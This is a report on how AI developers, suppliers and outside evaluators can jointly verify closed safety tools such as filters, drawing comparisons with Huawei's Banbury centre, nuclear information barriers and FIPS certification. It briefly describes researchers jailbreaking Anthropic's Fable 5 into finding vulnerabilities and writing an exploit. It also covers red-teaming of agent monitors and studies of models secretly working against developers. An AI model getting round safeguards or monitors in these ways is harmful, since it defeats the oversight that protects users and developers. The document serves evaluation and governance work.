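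Repeating that work would have taken infrastructure and skills that few organizations outside the major AI companies have, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). So OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang, to review its methods and results. The reviewers saw an early draft of the research paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors.

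OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. METR (2025) writes that OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

The difference probably comes from one urgent request for clear criteria on when a model counts as "High". OpenAI lists this request as done, but METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it never showed them to METR. The reviewers could therefore examine how OpenAI produced its scores but not which scores would have changed its conclusion.

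The review improved the tests. One of them, ProtocolQA, asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It mattered a great deal because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for extra checks on this test. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. The correction presumably made the models look safer. Other changes worked in the opposite direction. OpenAI made its simulated attacker stronger by adding training examples in which the model had to find deliberate errors in biology procedures.

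OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. For example, it declined to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best one, because it had already tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. Publishing these reasons lets outside experts dispute them, which they could not do if OpenAI had published only the number of recommendations it adopted.

OpenAI also required recommendations to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. The original guidelines covered protective measures too, but OpenAI later removed that topic. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It had to delete a comparison between the draft paper and the final one, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR's account appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after the weights became public, so nobody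 could use it to argue against the release beforehand.

A review of methods also can't catch a test that the developer ran wrongly or a result it misreported. In this case, SecureBio partly filled that gap by testing the fine-tuned model directly. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the open model it used for comparison, but was less reliable than o3.

### What a joint check should include

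The three cases share parts of a procedure, but none has all of it. A developer and the supplier of a sealed filter could combine the parts as follows.

Experts from both sides would first write down the claim, for example that at a threshold of 0.80 the filter misses at most 2% of harmful requests in five named categories. The claim should state what result would count as failure, which METR could not get from OpenAI. It also needs a scale for how serious a failure is, as a dispute over one of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

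Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government learned of their report and issued an export control directive on 12 June. Anthropic, the government and Amazon then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's tests confirmed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the remaining question was how serious the bypass was. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. CAISI tested the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and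 others on a shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

The two sides would then name the few people who may see protected material, with a security clearance or confidentiality agreement where needed. Keeping the same people helps, because complicated faults take time to find. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a US executive order from early June 2026 asks developers for new models 30 days before general release and divides the testing among several agencies. OpenAI and the UK institute spent much longer, about three months, on biological safeguards in 2025. A team new to a developer's systems would also have to spend some of the 30 days learning how they work.

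The two sides could test the tool on synthetic prompts and also run it in shadow mode on real traffic. The developer would share error counts by category and a few reworded examples from the real traffic.

When results disagree, the parties can disclose information in stages. None of the published cases describes a formal procedure for this, but one could work as follows. Suppose the supplier says the filter missed 4 of 200 harmful test items and the developer says it missed 10. They first compare item numbers and labels, since somebody may have mixed up a file. For the items still in dispute, the owner of the test items gives the category of harm and the reason for the label, then a reworded version. As a last resort, one person from each side reads the original on the owner's premises and takes no copy. If they still disagree about all 6 items, the report should give the miss rate as 2%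 to 5% and explain why.

Finally, the experts should record what they did not examine, so that readers can work out which questions remain open. The best example is METR's review, which states that METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights, and that nobody asked it whether OpenAI's thresholds were justified. A record for a filter might state that the developer never saw its weights, that nobody tested it in Portuguese, and that the supplier has issued another version since the test.

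### How far to trust the published cases

Companies choose which collaborations to publish, and one that broke down or found nothing may never become public. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the government testing on the same day, and both describe it as a success. But the record isn't purely flattering, since OpenAI also disclosed the failed retest of GPT-5.5 and approved METR's criticism of its secret thresholds.

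The problem of self-reporting is harder to dismiss, because the company being checked usually controls what is published. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which require them to get written approval before publishing. One excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and it states that payment never depends on the result. It reviews publications to protect confidential information and correct factual errors, which is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the published text what other changes OpenAI asked for.

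Close cooperation can also leave shared assumptions untested. For example, neither Irregular nor Anthropic checked whether the cyber environments were actually offline. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in these cases. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the UK institute used on GPT-5.5, and NNSA's examples shaped both the classifier's rules and its test. If NNSA's examples left out a route to a weapon, the test would probably have left it out too. A simple precaution is to have someone who has worked with neither team write some of the test items.

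None of these accounts includes a controlled comparison of joint and separate checking. OpenAI writes that deeper access made the UK institute's attacks more efficient, which is plausible, but neither organization describes a second team that tried the same attacks without that access. A fair trial would give two equally skilled teams the same safeguard and the same number of hours, but only one team would get design documents and scores. It would need several repetitions, because one clever attacker could determine the result of a single round.

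Such a trial would also give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the informed team finds 12 faults and the other team finds 8, including 6 that the informed team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the total is 16. Together the teams found 14, so they missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults first. Experts who share their notes every week can't make this estimate, because their findings are no longer independent. A developer that can afford it therefore has a reason to keep one team of testers out of the joint work.

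## What happened when other fields verified closed equipment jointly?

AI companies have practiced joint verification for only a few years, but other fields have faced the same problem for decades. British experts read the source code of Chinese telecoms equipment. Nuclear states looked for ways to prove that a sealed container held a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. Accredited laboratories still examine encryption products for buyers who never see the code.

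### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The government wanted to manage the risk of phone companies using Huawei's equipment in national networks. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it directed the centre. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Huawei had to approve the building before the centre could keep all of Huawei's source code there.

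An oversight board, created in 2014, reported to the government every year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited every year whether Huawei's headquarters was influencing the centre, but did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Annual Report 2018* offered "only limited assurance", mainly because nobody could show that the code HCSEC had read was the code running in British networks.

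A compiler turns the source code engineers write into a binary, the program the equipment runs. Inspecting the source provides evidence about the binary only if the binary was built from that source. The centre therefore wanted to compile the source and compare the result with the binary Huawei had shipped. The two didn't have to be identical, but the centre had to be able to explain any differences.

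Two problems prevented this. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code, and when it sent the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than before. Huawei also couldn't build its own products twice with the same result. After a lot of work by both sides, one of four pilot products could be built repeatably, and the board expected the rest of the range to follow by mid-2020.

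The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was more pessimistic. No British phone company had been able to install the one repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions they didn't have. The centre had also found that the builds differed because the machines that compiled the code contained leftovers from earlier builds, and because some of the compilers were long out of support and didn't always produce the same output. In 2010, NCSC's predecessor had asked Huawei to bring this under control. The centre reported many of the faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings, and access to the code gave the inspectors no power to make the company accept them.

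The board added that linking source to binary would not show the quality of either. The centre had also found problems with the quality of the code. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, as well as 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function for copying memory so that it called the unsafe one, and a reviewer who searched the code for unsafe calls would have missed these.

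At a meeting on its premises in Shanghai in 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing outside software, with some evidence that engineers followed it. NCSC then picked a component itself, OpenSSL, and had specific queries run on the live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known vulnerabilities.

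The centre was clearly good at finding faults. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies in 2018 alone. The board's criticism is also fairly credible because all its members agreed to the report, including those from Huawei. But Huawei (2019) went too far when it responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The board had reported only that NCSC did not believe the defects it had identified came from Chinese state interference. Without a verified link between the source code and the installed software, inspecting the source could not have ruled out a backdoor in that software.

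Huawei eventually made progress. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) confirmed the link for eight product builds, nearly ten years after the centre opened. Each build still needed a special project because Huawei's normal build process didn't produce this result, so NCSC doubted that the progress would last. Customers also used different versions of the same product, and in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. When Huawei fixed a set of critical vulnerabilities in another product, it introduced a new major fault.

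American sanctions then forced Huawei to replace US components, and the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to be equally confident in the modified products. In July 2020 the UK government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei’s Involvement in Telecoms Networks* reports that NCSC had advised ministers it could no longer guarantee that the risk would be reduced. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* still found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020, although Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year. The government has since closed the oversight board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

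### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors who verify nuclear disarmament need evidence that the object a country is about to dismantle is a warhead. A radiation detector can provide some. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which inspectors can use to measure the proportions of its isotopes and distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from other kinds. But the same measurements can reveal details of the warhead's design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them, so they can't share those details even with inspectors they trust.

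An information barrier is meant to solve this. In its simplest form, according to the UK government, the barrier processes data from a measuring device and shows the inspector only the result, such as a green light for "pass" or a red one for "fail". The device might check whether a sample contains at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, a common criterion for weapons-grade material.

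The inspector (the party checking the warhead) has to know that the device's green light reflects a real measurement and not a hidden switch. The host (the country that owns the warhead) has to know that the device neither stores nor transmits the measurements. Each side may therefore distrust a device that the other builds. The inspector also cannot take the device home afterwards to examine it, because it might still contain secrets.

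Random selection helps inspectors detect rigged equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one device, the inspector has only a 10% chance of picking it for the measurement. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector will take at least one of them apart. But this works only if the inspector can recognize a rigged device, which is difficult with modern electronics.

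In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed prototypes that checked agreed properties of plutonium behind an information barrier. These properties included its grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. The initiative ended without either country placing any weapons material under the planned inspections. Russian and American laboratories continued the technical work and demonstrated a system at Sarov, in Russia, in 2009. It had an open mode, in which both sides could see all the data from unclassified test material, and a closed mode for secret objects. Testing in the open mode helps inspectors trust the device, but it can't rule out a hidden function that operates only in the closed mode.

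Britain and Norway began their own project in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles for the exercises, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host with a mock dismantlement facility and Britain playing an inspector from a country without such weapons. During a first visit in December 2008, the teams negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to see. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that inspectors tested two jointly designed information barrier prototypes in June 2009, using a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. This was the first field test of the project's technology.

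Joint design removes one source of suspicion, because both sides know how the device is supposed to work, but it doesn't prove that a particular chip matches the design. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its transistors, without adding or moving any circuits. Nobody has an accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no hidden functions, and decades of arms control research have not produced a complex chip that rival states would both trust.

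One response is to use very simple or very old chips. Researchers at Princeton University built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope. No treaty inspection has used this device, so it is untested between real adversaries.

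Even a device that works exactly as claimed may not show that an object is a warhead. A green light might mean that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass, but a lump of plutonium that isn't a warhead could pass too. A device could instead compare each object with secret measurements of a reference warhead, but then somebody has to establish that the reference warhead was genuine. Specialists call this the initialisation problem.

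Work on these problems continued after the exercise. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two countries list confidence in the verification process as a separate area of research, alongside information barriers and managed access (rules for what inspectors may see on site). In IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, a larger group of countries judged that the available technologies offer a path to inspections by several countries, but that "tough challenges remain".

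### A certificate in place of the code

Encryption products have had a more routine system for decades. FIPS 140-3 is the current US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. NIST and Canada's cyber security agency run the validation programme together. The supplier chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which examines the design documents, source code and working product under a confidentiality agreement. Government reviewers check the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. The buyer sees the certificate and a public document on how to operate the module, but not the source code.

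The certificate applies only to a particular version of the module, tested on listed platforms and operated as the public document requires. It covers only what is inside a boundary that the supplier defines. The buyer is responsible for everything outside that boundary, including the rest of the product.

By January 2010 the German security firm SySS had found a way into encrypted USB sticks from several well-known brands. The sticks had been certified under the previous version of the standard. Their encryption was sound, but a program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the stick an unlocking code that was always the same. Anyone who sent that code could read the data without the password. In its initial analysis, NIST placed the fault in this program, outside the module it had certified. A guardrail could fail in the same way if it gave correct verdicts but the developer's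 software ignored them.

Laboratories have also missed faults inside the boundary. In 2007 a user found that a validated version of OpenSSL's encryption module produced random numbers that were much too predictable. The cause was a mistake in a self-test included to meet the standard. Fixing it meant changing the code, and the changed code was no longer validated.

The same conflict arises with every security fix. US federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive information, and NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unprotected. An agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate. The programme limits this problem by matching the review to the change. Changes that don't affect security need only a short review, fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities have a faster route, and major changes require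 full validation.

Delays make this worse, as suppliers have often waited more than a year for the government's review after the laboratory had finished. To reduce the backlog, NIST has issued some interim certificates after a shorter review. These are valid for two years instead of the usual five. A supplier that retrains its filter every month could not work with such delays.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

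| | Huawei centre | Information barriers | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the internals | Cleared staff employed by the supplier's subsidiary | Both sides see the device's design; only the host knows the warhead's | An accredited laboratory |
| Who trusts whom | Government and phone companies trust the centre; Huawei trusts it with its code | Neither side trusts a device that the other could have altered | The buyer trusts the laboratory and the government reviewers |
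| What was missed or left open | For years, whether the inspected source matched the installed software | Whether the electronics had hidden functions | Faults outside the boundary, and some inside it |
| Effect of a change | New analysis for each version | New devices need new checks | The certificate no longer applies until somebody reviews the change |

The source-to-binary problem takes a different form for a classifier, whose weights are like the binary and whose training data and training program are like the source. Training usually involves randomness and small rounding differences, so an inspector who repeats it is unlikely to get exactly the same weights. Even with full access, it would be hard to prove that a filter came from the disclosed training data. But if the supplier allows it, the developer can test the finished weights directly and check their hash later to confirm that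 they haven't changed. That makes a filter's integrity easier to establish than that of Huawei's equipment.

Reading a classifier's internals, however, reveals much less than reading source code. The centre's experts could recognize an unsafe memory function in code and explain why it was dangerous, but no expert can read several billion weights and see that the filter will miss a nerve agent request written as a poem. White-box access to a classifier mainly allows stronger tests, not the line-by-line inspection done in Banbury.

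The comparison is weakest for specifications. The standard encryption algorithm AES has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so a laboratory can check the module's outputs against known answers. An information barrier can compare a ratio with a number both sides have agreed on. A filter for harmful requests has no such specification, because people disagree about borderline cases and nobody can list every harmful request in advance. A laboratory could certify only the filter's error rate on a particular test set.

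Some parts of AI safety components do have exact specifications. A laboratory could certify that matching software computes the right hashes, that a guardrail reads all of a long text, or that a cyber test environment blocks every outside connection. The last certification would have been valuable to Irregular's customers in 2026.

Writers on AI have drawn mainly on the nuclear cases, usually when considering agreements between countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods despite their rivalry. They conclude that research on verifying AI may also suit such cooperation, but warn that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. One of their examples supports the case for simple devices.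 In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation, partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. Krawec attributes the agency's success to checking what countries declare against its own inspections and other sources, such as news reports and scientific papers. A developer could likewise check a supplier's claims against its own tests and other customers' reports. But the IAEA's tools mostly detect undeclared material or activity, so similar tools for AI could help to show that a supplier had hidden a fault or a new version, but not how well its filter works.

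Some recent proposals for AI treaties are designed to work without a chip that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, which has no electronics, would copy the data entering and leaving a data centre, and each side would process its copy on its own machines. The inspecting side's machine could send out only short fingerprints of the data, which the owner could check first. Nobody has yet built these early designs at scale. They are meant for rival states with powerful intelligence services, and would probably be excessive for a developer and a supplier who can rely on a contract and a court.

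## Who may vouch for the result, and what do rules require?

A supplier and a developer who hide parts of their systems from each other may agree to show them to a third-party verifier, which then reports whether the supplier's safety tool works. Readers have to take much of the report on trust. They have better reason to trust it if the verifier is competent, had enough access, doesn't depend on either company for money, and was free to say what it had to leave out.

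### Competence, money and time

Verifiers that are both competent and independent are hard to find. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that only a few dozen organizations worldwide evaluate AI systems. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the AI companies during their careers.

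METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator (one that works inside the company), has a more obvious conflict of interest because another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release addressed this.

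A verifier of a supplied component should also disclose its ties to the supplier. Suppliers pay accredited laboratories too, but government reviewers check the laboratories' work, and AI evaluators don't yet have such reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, along with waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies.

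Even a competent and independent verifier can run out of time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio couldn't change the deadline and had to reduce the scope of its tests. It published these figures, so readers know to give its results less weight.

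### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
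- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the conclusions.

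How long an audit takes matters less if its conclusions soon go out of date. The paper warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change. It recommends that each report state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions expire when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They would monitor fast-changing ones continuously and investigate again after major releases or serious incidents.

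The levels grade audits of a developer's claims, so they don't directly cover a supplier's claims. An audit would include an outside filter as part of the developer's systems, but an AAL-2 audit could still reveal little about it if the supplier withheld the filter's weights and test data from the auditor. If the developer repeated the supplier's error rate in its own safety report, the rate would become a developer's claim for the auditor to verify. A developer that expects such audits should therefore have its contract with the supplier guarantee the auditor access to the filter.

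Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits. They acknowledge that rapid growth could lower quality and turn auditing into a box-ticking exercise.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR had already tried this in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pilot found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot is good evidence that access helps, although one person examined only part of the monitoring.

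Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Reuters describes three tiers that the company is developing:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
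2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second tier. METR is in this tier.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

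The ban on customer data would limit any check of a filter. METR could attack the filter and test it on synthetic prompts, but presumably couldn't read real flagged conversations to see how many were flagged by mistake. Someone at Anthropic, or a model in an enclave, would have to judge those conversations.

METR has already shown how a reviewer can tell readers about evidence they can't see. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence.

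### The dispute over publication

Before the METR announcement, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said that as of 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. This conflicted with the companies' public statements. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

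Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

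The companies defend secrecy partly because disclosure could help attackers. They also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues agree that working on site increases this risk, because evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they work for a competitor.

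Evaluators answer that the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A developer could remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding while claiming to protect its intellectual property. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside, because the companies can withdraw it. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

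A developer can justify withholding some details, particularly those that would help someone bypass a safeguard, but not hiding that something is missing. From a sentence such as "the company removed evidence that affects our second conclusion", readers learn to be cautious, while an attacker or competitor learns almost nothing they can use. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar compromise. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. They would refer serious unresolved concerns to the board, and to a government body if that fails.

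Developers can also influence a report in less visible ways. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, wrote about the Hugging Face incident. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. A clause on publication rights cannot fully remove that pressure while developers choose whom to invite.

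### OpenAI's arrangements up to December 2026

OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter than Anthropic's terms for METR. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

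On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are evaluators. Goodfire is a research lab that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
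| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

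Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

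In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore learn about problems in internal-only models, but the public won't learn about them from Transluce's report.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before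 any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors too. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm that OpenAI often has this approval role.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Altman's promise went further than the November terms, so the criticism is fair. Still, Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals is an improvement on the summer's terms. Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December, so there is no finished report yet from which to judge how well that right works.

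None of the four assessors has the announced task of checking a component from an outside supplier. As thezvi points out, none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either.

### The October dismissals

Employees often know best which records evaluators should ask for, so evaluators depend on their willingness to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

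According to Korbak, OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three fired researchers warned that their dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

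OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes and denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI didn't specify what information the researchers had mishandled, and Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports no details from either side that would settle the matter.

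Whichever account is right, an employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to share may tell evaluators nothing. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator before work starts, would protect the employees and the company's secrets. The same list could cover a supplier's engineers when they talk to a developer.

### What the rules require

AI-specific rules mostly address the developer as a whole. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in NPR's report that legal mandates are needed to correct the imbalance of power, and NPR wrote that no law yet required third-party evaluations. Illinois' SB 315 comes close to such a mandate. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section of the law that sets out their duties. The developers must also publish a framework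 describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them.

An outside filter could be one of those measures, so the framework might have to cover how third parties assess it. But the audit checks compliance with the law, and a developer could comply fully while using a weak filter, so someone would still have to test the filter. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* discusses a similar review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. It argues that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but that they also add costs and information security risks.

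California's legislature has considered two bills about verifiers. An early 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A filter's supplier might have sought a certificate for its own classifier, but the draft didn't require developers to buy certified components. Legal protection would encourage companies to accept checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them, but set no standard for the components being audited.

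Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties under the Act. A developer could use this requirement to demand a closed filter's test results. But the article doesn't explicitly require the supplier to hand over the filter's weights, and it exempts most tools released publicly under free and open-source licences. It also doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot just because the chatbot has a filter.

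The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose whether to sign, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories ensure "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The code allows exceptions, for example when a company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The requirement concerns evaluations of the model, so it applies to a supplied benchmark only if the evaluator chooses to use it, and to a supplied filter only if the evaluator tests the model with the filter switched on.

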